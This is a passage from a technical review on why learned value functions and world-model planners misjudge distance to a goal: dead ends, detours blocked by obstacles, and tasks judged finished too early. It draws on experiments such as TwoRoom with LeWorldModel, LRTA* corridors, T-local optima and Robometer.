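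None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion steps, and every method failed completely at the hardest cube task. Performance often levelled off far below full success. A network 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

One proposed cause of these errors is a long horizon, meaning many steps between the state and the goal. Because of bootstrapping, a small bias in each update adds up along the route. If every update makes the goal look 0.05 steps too near, then from 512 steps away it looks about 26 steps too near.

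To isolate this effect, they built a combination lock, a line of states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered the whole lock evenly, so it had no gaps. One agent learned with ordinary one-step updates. The other used 64-step updates, which add up 64 recorded rewards before relying on an estimate, so its values depended on a much shorter chain of estimates. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step agent's performance fell faster than the other's, and its values were much further from the truth. The two agents had similar TD errors, so monitoring the training error alone would not have revealed the difference.

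Longer updates improved results on many of the real tasks too. SHARSA, which combines them with subgoals, was the only method to make real progress on all four, though it didn't master them. But a 64-step update uses the recorded agent's own steps, so detours in the demonstrations become a problem again. Park and colleagues note that such methods assume near-optimal behaviour within short segments.

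It is also unclear whether the value function is the part that needs more data. In the 2024 comparison, Park and colleagues varied the data for the value function and the data for the policy separately, in 15,488 training runs across eight environments. The method of turning values into actions often mattered more than the method of learning them, though antmaze-large was the exception. On exorl-walker, the same IQL value function led to scores of 99, 140 or 191, depending on which method turned its values into actions.

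This carries over only in part to planners, which have no separate policy network that must learn to choose actions with high values. A planner searches and takes the highest-valued option, much like the method that scored 140, which samples likely actions and picks among them by value.

More generally, Park and colleagues found that when agents trained on recorded data kept learning by acting, in many environments the policy's errors fell on the states the agent itself visited but stayed flat on the recorded states. The agents had already learned what they could about the recorded states from the original data. Errors on the states the agent visited best predicted success. Adding noise to an expert's actions during data collection made the demonstrations worse but generally improved the results, because the noisy expert visited more of the states an agent might stray into.

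Hansen and Wang similarly argue that dynamics models make false predictions mainly because of poor data coverage. In their training data, the top 20 of 200 tasks had 26% of the frames, while the bottom 20 had 0.7%. Sampling every task with equal frequency reduced the errors without any new data. Fifty trajectories, collected by targeting situations where the model's predictions were unstable, were enough to adapt it to an unfamiliar environment. But poor coverage doesn't fully explain the errors in value functions, because the one-step values in the combination lock were wrong even with complete coverage.

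### Which errors respond to amount

None of these experiments counted dead ends, blocked paths and premature completions separately as the data grew, so we have to infer from the causes how each error should respond to more data.

More data should reduce errors about blocked paths, provided the data come from new layouts. Successful trajectories include detours, so they can show, for example, that a cell beside a wall is 7 steps from the goal when the map suggests 2. A small data set may lack such examples, and more trajectories through the same few mazes would help much less. If the demonstrators wander on their detours, the value function will still overestimate the length of the open route.

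When a value function rates a dead end as close to the goal, more successful demonstrations won't correct the error, because none of them contains a dead end. Correcting it takes failed trajectories labeled as failures. The results with CureWM suggest that a few hundred failures that branch off from successes help more than the same number of unrelated failures. But those failures were dropped cups and missed grasps, some of which a robot could recover from, so it is a guess that the result extends to true dead ends.

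More data would only partly cure premature completion. Every successful demonstration passes through states that are almost finished, and each of these states has a label of at least 1. More demonstrations therefore teach the network that the task is unfinished while one block is misplaced, especially if a different block comes last each time. They can't stop the network from relying on a cue that is present at the end of every demonstration, such as the retracted arm. Correcting that requires data from attempts that stopped too early, with a check that the goal was unmet.

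In principle, more data reduces errors in ranking distant states, but it does so slowly when sampling noise causes them. When the errors came from bias due to long chains of updates, a billion steps were not enough, and shortening the chain helped more than enlarging the data set.

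## Why can a state look closer to the goal than it is?

How far a state is from the goal depends on whether a route exists and how many actions it takes. False goal proximity arises when a learned value function relies instead on a simpler cue, such as nearness on the map or similarity to the goal image.

### An enclosed cell two squares from the goal

Suppose agents in many recorded mazes took an average of 1.1 steps for every square between them and the goal, counting squares along rows and columns. A network trained on their trajectories could learn to estimate the remaining steps by just multiplying the number of squares by 1.1.

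In a new maze, an agent stands three squares from the goal and has two possible moves. One drops it off a ledge into a cell two squares from the goal, with traps on the other three sides and no way back up. The other leads to a safe cell four squares away from the goal, with an open route to it.

| Next cell | Squares to the goal | Learned estimate | True steps-to-goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
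| Enclosed cell below the ledge | 2 | 2.2 | ∞ |
| Safe cell | 4 | 4.4 | 4 |

A greedy agent chooses the smaller estimated distance, 2.2 rather than 4.4, and drops off the ledge. Every move from there ends in a trap. Yet the rule's estimate for the safe cell is only 10% off, and it may be just as accurate for every state in the training data.

The agent can't recover from this mistake because it can't climb back up the ledge. Any estimate above 4.4 for the enclosed cell would make the agent choose the safe cell, so the network wouldn't need to output infinity to prevent the mistake. But something in training has to raise that estimate.

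### Why finite step counts don't teach infinity

When a network is trained by regression on step counts with a squared-error loss, its best prediction for states it can't tell apart is the average of their labels. That average is finite and never exceeds the largest label, so an enclosed cell that resembles labelled cells also gets a finite estimate, even if it has no path to the goal.

Leaving out failed attempts also distorts the estimates for states from which the goal is reachable. Suppose ten agents pass through a cell beside a drop. Six reach the goal in five steps and four fall. Only the six successful attempts provide a step count, so the network learns to output 5 and ranks this cell above one from which every agent arrives in seven steps. The discounted encoding can include the falls as zeros, but only if the data set contains them. With γ = 0.95, the risky cell is then worth 0.6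 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.46 and the safe one 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70, so the safe cell ranks higher.

Temporal-difference updates can in principle push an estimate towards infinity. If the agent is confined to two cells, A and B, and can only move back and forth between them, the updates set V(A) to 1 + V(B) and V(B) to 1 + V(A). No finite numbers satisfy both equations, so the estimates keep rising as long as training continues.

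Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) use an update of this kind in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* to estimate how many steps away a proposed target is. If an episode ends anywhere but the target, the update treats the remaining distance as infinite. Each time an unreachable target comes up in training, its estimated distance moves towards infinity.

Unreachable targets have to appear in training, but they never do if every training goal is a state that the same trajectory visited. Zhao and colleagues warn that this carries a hidden risk of trusting unreachable targets, and that more training does not simply remove that risk.

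### Why a symmetric distance can't mark a trap

Latent distance between two vectors is also the same in both directions. In the example, dropping from the ledge takes one step and climbing back is impossible, but the latent distance is the same for both.

This also limits how far the trap can seem from the goal. Latent distance obeys the triangle inequality, so going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. If the distance is correct for the drop (1) and for the agent's current cell (5), the distance from the enclosed cell to the goal can be at most 1 + 5 = 6. At that distance, the greedy agent would still choose correctly, because 6 is more than 4. But a planner that compares the ends of longer plans would prefer the enclosed cell to a safe place seven steps from the goal.

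Picking up an object, like falling, can be a one-way change. Zhao and colleagues built a grid game in which the player collects a sword and a shield and can't put either down. The state just before the player picks up the sword looks almost the same as the state just after, but the player can't go back from the second to the first.

A score that allows for this has to treat the starting state and the target differently. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li et al., 2026) defines the ideal score as the yes-or-no answer to whether an agent starting at s can reach g within h steps. If no route exists, the answer is no for every h, so the network never has to output an infinite number.

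### Latent distance in two rooms

The most detailed measurements of this error come from TwoRoom, the simulated task in which a doorway joins two rooms. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) studied planning with LeWorldModel, a world model that encodes each image as a vector of 192 numbers. The planner uses CEM and scores plans by latent distance. With a LeWorldModel that Singh trained, it reached 94% of goals taken from 25 steps later in a recording, but only 26% of goals taken from 100 steps later, with 50 test episodes for each distance.

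Singh ruled out prediction errors in the dynamics model as the cause. These errors can build up over a long rollout, so Singh compared predicted vectors with the encodings of real later frames. After 25 steps, which is as far as the planner looks ahead, the error was 9% of what it would have been if the model had predicted no movement. After 75 steps it was only 19%.

The score was at fault. Singh encoded images of the agent at different positions and compared latent distance with true distance in the arena, which is roughly 190 units across.

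| True distance | Pairs of positions | Mean latent distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–20 | 648 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 1,288 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 1,208 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 1,329 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 960 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 733 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 691 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 283 | 19.9 |

The overall correlation between latent distance and actual distance from the goal was only 0.426. Latent distance rises over the first few dozen units of actual distance, is nearly flat from about 80 and falls slightly beyond about 120. On average, a position 200 units from the goal therefore gets a slightly better score than one 110 units away, so the planner can treat moving away from the goal as progress.

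The fall is less certain than the flat stretch because it is less than 4% and the longest distances presumably involve only a few positions near the edges, since 7,140 pairs is exactly the number that 120 positions would produce. The flat stretch alone is enough to mislead a planner. When all its options end far from the goal, the planner chooses between them based on small differences unrelated to distance.

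The planner's behaviour fits these measurements. It reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. Of its 37 failures on the long-range test, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began, at a median of 1.41 times the starting distance.

The original weights released by the LeWorldModel team had the same flat stretch. Singh also compared four versions of the model and found that long-range success rose with the rank correlation between latent and true distance. The correlations were 0.42, 0.45, 0.85 and 0.87, and the success rates were 14%, 26%, 66% and 80%. However, the two better versions also used a shorter history of frames and a different encoding of actions, so either difference could explain the pattern.

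### What changed when only the score changed

The vectors did contain the agent's position, since a linear formula could recover it from their 192 numbers with an average error of 1.7 units. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why position has so little effect on latent distance. The paper splits the difference between each predicted vector and the goal vector into the part that encodes position and the rest. The position part made up less than 1% of the squared distance. A planner that used only that part succeeded in 90.8% of episodes, compared with 1.7% for a planner that used only the rest.

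Singh tried two replacements for latent distance, leaving the encoder, dynamics model and search unchanged. One was the distance between decoded positions. The other was a learned temporal distance from a small network, trained without position data, that takes two encoded frames from the same recording and predicts how many steps separate them.

| Score | Correlation with true distance | Distance across the wall, relative to the same room | Success, goals 25 steps later | Success, goals 100 steps later |
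| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent distance | 0.43 | 0.96 | 94% | 26% |
| Decoded position | 0.99 | 1.00 | 92% | 88% |
| Learned temporal distance | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% | 98% |

The learned temporal distance solved 37 long-range episodes that latent distance had failed, and the reverse happened only once. This difference is far too large to be chance. With a limit of 50 steps instead of 150, the learned temporal distance still reached 92% of the goals, compared with 20% for latent distance.

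The wall column compares pairs of positions equally far apart on the map. When the wall lies between them, the learned temporal distance is on average 24% larger than when they share a room, while latent distance is 4% smaller. Decoded position doesn't account for the wall because it measures straight-line distance. Singh concludes that planning worked best with the learned score because it reflects reachability, even though it predicts map distance less accurately than decoded position.

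The data support that explanation only weakly. Of the two replacements, the learned score solved 49 of the 50 episodes and decoded position solved 44 of the same 50. Even if the learned score solved every episode that decoded position did, the two would differ on only five episodes, and all five would favor the same replacement by chance about one time in 16.

An earlier experiment raises further doubt about the role of the wall. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) selected 110 pairs of goals at matched distances, one in the agent's room and one across the wall. With latent distance and an early version of the model, the planner reached 79% of the same-room goals and 40% of the others. After Singh corrected the scale of the actions given to that model, the gap shrank from 39 points to 13. With the version that the later study repaired, the planner reached 15%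 of the same-room goals and 21% of those across the wall, a difference that could be chance. Latent distance did badly on that model even without a wall in the way, so most of the later study's improvement probably came from using a score that kept rising with distance.

The learned temporal distance is also symmetric, because Singh combined the network's outputs for both orders of each pair. This does no harm in TwoRoom, where the agent can walk back the way it came. Li, Wang and colleagues found that averaging the two orders improved the ranking of candidate plans on all three models they tested. But Singh's network could not represent that the drop in the ledge example is one-way.

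### Real frames and imagined ones

The learned temporal distance did much worse with the original LeWorldModel weights. Planning with it reached only 34% of the long-range goals, compared with 14% for latent distance and 70% for decoded position.

Singh attributes this to a mismatch between training and use. The network learned from encodings of real frames, but during planning it scores encodings predicted by the dynamics model. If the predictions are accurate, the two kinds of input are nearly the same. With Singh's own model, the network's average error rose only 3%, from 12.5 frames on real encodings to 12.9 on predicted ones. With the original weights, which predict less accurately, it rose 74%, from 10.4 to 18.0 frames. A value function can therefore be accurate on real states and still rate a predicted state as too close to the goal.

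Singh then retrained the network on both real and predicted encodings, which reduced the increase from 74% to 11%. The 34% success rate was measured with this retrained network, so the mismatch Singh measured doesn't fully explain the failure. One possible reason is that the predicted encodings used for training came from recorded actions, while CEM also tries unrecorded sequences, which may lead to stranger predictions. Singh suggests that decoded position held up better because a linear formula's errors grow more gradually than a neural network's on unfamiliar inputs.

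*Predictive but Not Plannable* also trains its reachability score on both predicted and real encodings, for the same reason. Its method raised LeWorldModel's success on a navigation task called Wall from 52.8% to 83.6%, but it also trained the dynamics model on longer rollouts, so the reachability training may not account for the whole gain. Training only on real frames can also work. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a temporal distance this way, and it raised average success on distant TwoRoom goals from 7.0% to 96.7% across three LeWorldModels trained with different random seeds. When they shuffled the time labels before training, success fell to zero.

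That result makes Singh's main finding more credible, which matters because the study is a single-author preprint with one training run per model and 50 episodes per test. However, both results come from the same toy environment. The long-range goals in Singh's test are also unusual. Recordings stop at 101 frames, so a goal 100 steps later can only come from an episode in which the data-collecting agent ran out of time, as Singh notes in the earlier paper. That agent had often wandered, and the repaired planner typically reached the same goals in 24 to 49 steps.

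### The same error with plenty of data and with little

Latent distance failed in TwoRoom despite ample data. LeWorldModel learned from 10,000 recorded episodes of a very simple task, and its vectors contained the agent's position almost perfectly. But it was trained only to predict the next vector and keep the vectors spread out, which doesn't tie latent distance to the number of steps between states. So when a planner mistakes nearness or likeness for reachability, a small data set isn't necessarily the cause.

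A score learned from step counts can still fail when data is scarce. Li, Wang and colleagues trained their temporal distance on different amounts of data, using one of their three models and 40 test episodes. With 5,000 recorded frames and 20,000 training pairs, the planner succeeded in 17.5% of episodes. With 100,000 of each, it succeeded in 90%. When the training used 100,000 pairs of frames at most 50 steps apart, the planner succeeded in 35% of episodes, compared with 97.5% when the same number of pairs was drawn evenly from the full range.

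In another test, they kept the amount of data fixed and changed where it came from. They trained two networks on 25,000 states and 50,000 pairs each, with the true length of the shortest route as the label. One network's training data included no states within 95 units of the doorway, and its planner reached none of the 100 goals. Half of the other network's training states lay within 70 units of the doorway, and its planner reached all 100 goals.

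About half of the pairs in each training set crossed the wall, so the network that failed had been trained on many correct distances between the rooms. But its training set had no examples from the area that every route between the rooms passes through, so it had to estimate distances there from examples elsewhere.

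## Why does a value function point into a blocked path?

When an obstacle stands between an agent and its goal, the way around it often starts with a move away from the goal. If a value function has learned little more than apparent distance to the goal, it rates that move below staying still or moving towards the obstacle. A planner following these ratings stalls in front of the obstacle or moves back and forth there. Roboticists and search researchers encountered this detour problem decades before anyone planned with values learned from camera images.

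### A corridor that runs past the goal

*Effects of Self-Knowledge* (Bulitko, 2017), a paper on video-game characters, shows how the problem arises on a small grid. A corridor five cells long runs down column 1. The goal is in column 3, level with the third cell of the corridor, and a wall fills column 2 except in the top row. A straight step has length 1 and a diagonal step about 1.41. The agent's estimate for each cell is the length of the shortest path to the goal if there were no wall.

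| Corridor cell | Estimate without the wall | True cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 2.83 | 3.41 |
| Row 2 (start) | 2.41 | 3.83 |
| Row 3 | 2.00 | 4.83 |
| Row 4 | 2.41 | 5.83 |
| Row 5 | 2.83 | 6.83 |

The best route from row 2 goes diagonally up into the gap, diagonally down on the other side, and then one step down to the goal. But row 3 has the lowest estimate of all the cells next to the agent, so a greedy agent moves down. From row 3, both possible moves lead to a cell with a higher estimate. The agent will stay there forever if it is allowed to, and otherwise it will keep stepping to row 2 or row 4 and coming straight back. Uni-Plan's turn towards the apple behind the table is the same kind of mistake.

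Bulitko's agent eventually gets out because it uses LRTA*, an algorithm Richard Korf published in 1990. Before leaving a cell, LRTA* raises that cell's estimate to the length of the best-looking next step plus the estimate at the cell it leads to. From row 2, the agent walks to the bottom of the corridor and back, raising estimates as it goes, until the gap at the top looks better than another trip down. The whole journey is 10.4 long instead of 3.83. Search researchers call the dip in estimates around row 3 a heuristic depression, and the agent has to raise those estimates before it can leave. A planner that uses a fixed network can't do this unless it stores the corrections outside the network.

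### Potential fields and plateaus

In robotics, the problem goes back to artificial potential fields, which Oussama Khatib introduced in 1986. The goal exerts an imaginary pull on the robot, each obstacle pushes it away, and the robot moves in the direction of the combined force. In effect, the robot rolls downhill on a surface whose lowest point is meant to be the goal. If the pull and the pushes cancel out somewhere else, the surface has a local minimum there and the robot stops.

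Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, argued from a mathematical analysis that such shortcomings are inherent in potential-field methods. They had built such a method two years earlier, but gave up the approach after identifying four drawbacks. In 1992, Elon Rimon and Daniel Koditschek published a way to construct navigation functions, which are potentials whose only local minimum is at the goal. However, the construction requires knowing the shape of the free space in advance.

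Planners that use symbolic rules have the same difficulty. Many estimate the remaining steps by solving a simplified problem in which actions never undo anything, so a truck that drives from one town to another counts as being in both. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, analysed 30 standard planning domains under an idealised version of this estimate, the length of the shortest solution to the simplified problem. For each domain, he asked how many steps it can take to escape local minima, where every neighbouring state has a higher estimate, and plateaus, which he calls benches, where all the estimates are equal.

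Thirteen of the 30 domains have no local minima and no dead ends that go undetected by the estimate. Four more have local minima, but the number of steps needed to leave one stays below a fixed limit however large the problem gets. Six domains do have undetected dead ends. FF, a planner that Hoffmann helped develop, escapes from minima and plateaus by breadth-first search, trying all sequences of one action, then all of two, and so on until it finds a state with a better estimate. The effort grows exponentially with the number of steps to the exit, so the search is fast only when the exit is close. These estimates used no training data, so a shortage of data isn't the only possible cause of local minima and undetected dead ends.

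### Standing still with perfect predictions

An accurate dynamics model can show that the way ahead is closed. In the preprint *Aim Short to Reach Far*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove that this isn't enough to solve the problem when the planner looks only a few steps ahead and scores outcomes by their distance to the goal.

In their construction, every state lies on the curve (s, s²), which has the shape of a valley. The agent starts on the left slope, with s between −1.5 and −1, and the goal is at s = 2, higher up on the right slope. Each action increases s by any amount from 0 to 1/8. The planner considers every possible sequence of five actions, knows exactly where each one ends, and picks the one that ends closest to the goal. It measures closeness by the squared straight-line distance

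D(s) = (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)²

The only route leads down through the bottom of the valley, and this distance grows for most of the way down.

| s | Position | Squared distance to the goal | Fewest actions left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.5 | (−1.5, 2.25) | 15.3 | 28 |
| −1 | (−1, 1) | 18.0 | 24 |
| −0.25 | (−0.25, 0.06) | 20.6 | 18 |
| 0.375 | (0.375, 0.14) | 17.5 | 13 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 10.0 | 8 |
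| 2 (goal) | (2, 4) | 0 | 0 |

The derivative, D′(s) = 2(s − 2)(2s² + 4s + 1), is positive between about −1.71 and −0.29. Five actions move the agent by at most 5/8, so from any starting point it gets no further than s = −0.375, and the distance rises all the way there. Doing nothing therefore scores best. The agent then faces the same choice again, so it never moves.

Letting the agent move in both directions doesn't help. The agent backs up the left slope to s ≈ −1.71, where the squared distance has a local minimum of 14.9, and stays there, 30 actions from the goal.

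The same planner reaches the goal if it aims in turn at a series of points along the curve, at s = −7/8, −1/4, 3/8, 1, 13/8 and 2. Each point is within five actions of the one before, so the planner can find a plan that lands on it exactly, and it chooses that plan because the remaining distance is zero. Looking further ahead would also work. From s = −1.5, the squared distance first drops below its starting value after 17 full-length actions, so a planner that looked that far ahead would set off.

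### Aiming at a recorded waypoint

To test how much this matters in practice, Liu and colleagues used trained LeWorldModels, unchanged, on four simulated tasks: moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube), pushing a T-shaped block into position (PushT), bringing a two-jointed arm to given angles (Reacher), and TwoRoom. Each task had 128 pairs of start and goal, with the goal taken from 100 to 150 actions after the start in a recording. CEM searched five actions ahead and scored outcomes by latent distance. They varied only the image from which the planner measured that distance.

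Their method, Anchored Planning, chooses a nearby target from the recordings:

1. Search the recorded trajectories for a segment that begins like the current image and ends like the goal image.
2. Take the frame five actions after the beginning of that segment as the waypoint.
3. Use CEM to find the five actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the waypoint.
4. Execute them, take a new image and start again with a shorter segment.

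| Task | CEM aiming at the goal | CEM aiming at a waypoint | Copying the recorded actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cube | 7.0% | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| PushT | 2.3% | 69.5% | 51.6% |
| Reacher | 25.8% | 75.8% | 99.2% |
| TwoRoom | 1.6% | 46.9% | 99.2% |
| Mean | 9.2% | 59.8% | 83.0% |

On a separate set of starts and goals, CEM averaged 9.0% when aimed at the final goal and 58.8% when aimed at a waypoint. Searching harder for the final goal barely helped, and two rounds of CEM aimed at a waypoint beat thirty aimed at the goal on every task, though only by 8.6% to 2.3% on PushT.

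Another test measured how much perfect predictions would improve success. The planner chose the first five actions from eight recorded sequences, and the agent then copied recorded actions. On Cube, choosing by predicted distance to the final goal led to 67.2% success. Replacing the predictions with true outcomes from the simulator raised this to 73.4%, but choosing by predicted distance to the waypoint gave 78.9%. On PushT, the corresponding figures were 39.1%, 43.0% and 53.1%. Changing the target therefore recovered more of the lost success than perfect predictions did. On Reacher and TwoRoom, every way of choosing led to at least 95% success, so the first five actions mattered little.

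The failed runs partly fit the explanation that the planner does not take detours. Liu and colleagues counted a failure as a stall if the agent and any object it had to move stayed almost still over the last ten decisions. When the planner's target was the final goal, 100 of 125 failures on PushT and all 119 on Cube were stalls. When it used waypoints, all 89 successes on PushT included a detour, meaning the distance to the goal rose noticeably above its lowest value so far. Detours make sense on PushT because the pusher may have to go round the block to reach the side it needs to push.

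But only 42 of 126 failures on TwoRoom were stalls, and none of the 95 on Reacher were. An agent that swings back and forth would not count as stalled, so some of the other failures may still be detour failures, but nobody has checked. Stalling also isn't specific to distant targets, since 36 of the 39 PushT failures with waypoints were stalls.

The last column of the table shows that on three of the four tasks, the agent did better by copying the actions from the best-matching recording, without any planning. Planning towards a waypoint was more useful when the agent's situation differed from the recorded one. After Liu and colleagues disturbed the starting position with five unrelated actions, copying succeeded in 18.0% of PushT runs and planning towards a waypoint in 64.8%.

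The method also uses information that a robot with a new goal would lack. As the run goes on, the planner shortens the segments it looks for, based on the number of actions between the start and the goal in the recording. In a variant that picks among recorded action sequences instead of using CEM, keeping the segment length fixed cut average success from 83.8% to 9.6%. In effect, the planner was given part of the steps-to-goal estimate. Recordings were plentiful, at 8,000 or more per task, but CEM still reached 56.6% success with a tenth of them.

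### Local optima in a learned value

Nobody had trained LeWorldModel's latent distance to count steps. Bagatella and Martius found the same kind of trap in values that they had trained specifically for reaching goals, and gave it a formal definition. A state s* is a T-local optimum of a value function V if

max V(s′) over all states > V(s*) > max V(s′) over the other states reachable from s* in one step

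T is the operator that lists the states reachable in one step. Two cells on either side of a wall may touch on the map, but the agent can't move between them in one step. If the agent can stay at s*, a greedy planner will keep it there.

The depth of a T-local optimum is the largest number of steps within which the agent can't reach a better-rated state. In Bulitko's corridor, row 3 has depth 2, because the agent needs at least three steps to reach a cell with an estimate below 2. On the curve, if every action is either a full step or no step, the start at s = −1.5 has depth 16. An overrated dead end may have no finite depth, because no number of steps leads from it to a better-rated state.

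Bagatella and Martius prove that the exact value γ^d* never has a T-local optimum. While the goal is reachable, each step of delay multiplies the value by γ, so some possible next state has a strictly higher value, which is also why greedy planning works on exact values. If the goal is unreachable, the state and all its successors have a value of 0, so the state's value is no higher than theirs. Any T-local optimum in a learned goal-reaching value is therefore an estimation error.

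A planner stays at a local optimum if its horizon is no greater than the optimum's depth, even with perfect predictions and search. If its horizon exceeds the depth of every local optimum and actions have deterministic outcomes, carrying out the whole plan brings the agent to a state with a higher learned value. The proof doesn't guarantee that this state is closer to the goal.

Their experiments covered four simulated environments, with 200,000 recorded steps in each:

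- steering a point mass through a large maze
- pressing buttons around a room in the right order
- pushing an object with a robot arm
- operating appliances in a kitchen

They compared a policy network, which in effect looks one step ahead, with a planner that searched up to 15 steps ahead using the same learned values. The planner generally did better, and its advantage was largest in the object-pushing task, where all the policies had similarly low success. Looking further ahead was not enough in the maze and the button task. A map of the learned values in the maze shows a corner where a greedy agent gets trapped.

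They also trained 30 value functions per environment and estimated how many states along each planned trajectory were T-local optima too deep for the planner. Failed trajectories tended to contain more of these states than successful ones, and in three environments the median for successful trajectories was zero. The estimates are noisy because they come from sampled actions, and a correlation doesn't prove that the local optima caused the failures. Still, the difference was clearest in the maze, which has long detours, and this fits the theory.

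### Replacing one long estimate with many short ones

To correct errors that reach beyond the planning horizon, Bagatella and Martius replace the network's long-distance estimates with estimates built from shorter distances. Their planner picks up to 1,000 recorded states, favouring rarely visited ones, and links them in a graph with the agent's state and the goal. Each link carries the learned value of getting from one state to the other. The planner then removes the links with the lowest values, which are the longest jumps, for as long as some path still connects the agent to the goal. The new estimate is the product of the values along the shortest remaining path. Because γ^a × γ^b = γ^(a+b), multiplying the values is the same as adding up the steps.

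Suppose a wall separates the agent from a goal that the network estimates is 6 steps away, while the open route takes 14. If the recorded states along the open route are 2 steps apart, the planner can remove every link longer than 2 steps and still reach the goal. This removes the misleading 6-step link and leaves a path of seven 2-step links. But if the wall is thin, the network may also estimate that a state just behind it is 2 steps away. The planner would then keep that link, and its path would go through the wall again. The method therefore needs accurate estimates of short distances, even at walls, and recorded states along the open route.

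Adding the graph raised success significantly in the maze and the button task, and the combination did well in all four environments. Choosing the recorded states uniformly at random made results on the long tasks much worse. In further tests with 50,000 and 100,000 steps, success rates fell, but the methods' relative performance stayed similar. Bagatella and Martius warn that when data is particularly sparse, pruning can leave wrong links in the graph, so the graph may reproduce the errors it was meant to remove.

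They also tried giving the agent the next state on the graph path as a target, which is closer to what Liu and colleagues do, but this did not work well. In the maze, the agent slowed down to avoid overshooting each nearby target. Liu and colleagues also found that waypoint distance matters. Their average success was 43.0% with waypoints one action ahead, 69.9% with three, 59.8% with five (their default) and 54.1% with ten.

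### A wrong score or a badly trained value

The two studies describe the same behaviour arising from different causes. One way to tell the causes apart is to ask whether the local optimum would remain after perfect training.

Latent distance could point into a blocked path because LeWorldModel's training doesn't tie it to the number of steps, and in the curve example a local optimum remained even when the predictions were exact. The remedy is to change the score or the target, or to plan far enough ahead to get past the local optimum.

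The true steps-to-goal function has no local optima, so any local optimum in a network trained to estimate it is an error. Data from places missing from the training set, better labels or a better training method could remove this error. A graph or a longer planning horizon works around it without changing the network.

Values trained on the recorded agents' own step counts lie in between. The proof for the optimal value also applies to the exact value of any fixed policy, even one that wanders. Some possible next state must have a higher value than the current one, because the current value is a discounted average of the next states' values. A greedy planner with those exact values would therefore never get stuck.

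The argument fails if the recorded agent changes its behaviour during a run, as Bulitko's does. That agent's runs from rows 2, 3 and 4 of the corridor have lengths of 10.4, 5.41 and 6.41. Even a network that predicted these lengths perfectly would have a local optimum in row 3, because the next cell on the only way out, in row 2, has an estimate almost twice as high. When Bulitko used these lengths as the agent's new estimates, the run from row 3 grew to 10.8, and the average path over all cells went from 1.25 to 1.39 times the shortest. On eight maps from commercial games, the same substitution also tended to lengthen paths at first. Correcting this kind of error requires labels that reflect the shortest route.

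## Why is a task judged finished too early?

If a learned score wrongly indicates that a task is finished, the agent stops trying or moves on to a subtask that depends on the unfinished one, whereas an agent stuck behind an obstacle can still try something else. The error arises partly because the last step often changes the image very little and common training labels give that small change little weight.

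### One detail at the end of a task

A table with seven of eight blocks in place looks almost the same as one with all eight. The difference can be even smaller, as when a plug touches its socket but isn't fully inserted. In their survey of progress estimates, Zhang and colleagues write that many models use sparsely sampled frames or sort progress into a few broad levels. Such models can miss precise alignment, slight object motion or an early loss of contact. Sometimes the last image can't show whether the task is finished. A pot that should be stirred three times looks the same after two stirs as after three.

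*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well vision-language models judge the outcome of 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. The models scored close to perfect when the outcome depended on an object's visible motion, but near chance when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no model had a balanced accuracy above 0.60. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing gives 0.5.

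The models also tended to err toward predicting success when the evidence was ambiguous. Evidence is usually ambiguous when a task is nearly finished, so premature completion is probably more common than overall accuracy suggests.

### What time-based labels teach

Many models that estimate progress are trained on successful demonstrations in which frame t of T has the label t/T. Suppose a demonstration has 100 frames and the last block reaches its place between frames 94 and 95. The label rises from 0.94 to 0.95, as much as between any other two consecutive frames. A network that ignores the block and only detects that the demonstration is nearly over therefore has almost no training error. If the label were the number of steps remaining, it would at least fall from 1 to 0 when the block reaches its place.

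A network that tracks time in this way can do very well in testing. Zhang and colleagues point out that a benchmark of steadily advancing, successful demonstrations can't be used to tell real progress from elapsed time, and they call for tests with failures, reversals, pauses and recoveries.

An experiment in *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can be. Robometer is a vision-language model that estimates progress and success for each frame of a robot video. For this experiment, the researchers trained versions of it on 1,709 successful demonstrations from the LIBERO simulator and tested them on a suite of tasks left out of training. The last column gives the average difference between the final scores of successful and failed attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

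| Training | Correlation of score with time | Final score of successes minus failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-based progress labels | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| The same, plus comparisons between pairs of videos | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| The same, plus 1,929 failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.46 |

The first version's scores followed time almost perfectly, but it gave failed attempts nearly the same final score as successful ones. Adding comparisons doubled the difference between those final scores, and adding failed attempts roughly doubled it again. Liang and colleagues made their LIBERO failures, for both training and testing, by adding random noise to the actions of successful demonstrations, so the gain from failed attempts may be smaller for other kinds of failure.

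Some of the video pairs include final frames of an unfinished task, which successful demonstrations lack. Liang and colleagues play part of a demonstration forwards and then backwards, so that the video ends with the work undone, and train the model to prefer the original. When they left these comparisons out of the full model's training, the difference in final scores on unfamiliar robots and scenes fell from 0.32 to 0.15. Leaving out any other type of comparison did less damage. Zhang and colleagues warn that artificial failures must be physically plausible, or the model may learn to recognise signs of editing.

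Robometer also has a separate output for success, which is hard to label because recordings often continue after the work is done, while the operator reaches for the stop button or the arm returns to rest. Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each data source and marked where each task was finished. They set one cutoff for each source, at the point by which 90% of the tasks they had watched were complete, and labeled every frame after it as a success. If the ten recordings are typical, about one recording in ten has frames labeled as successes before the task is finished.

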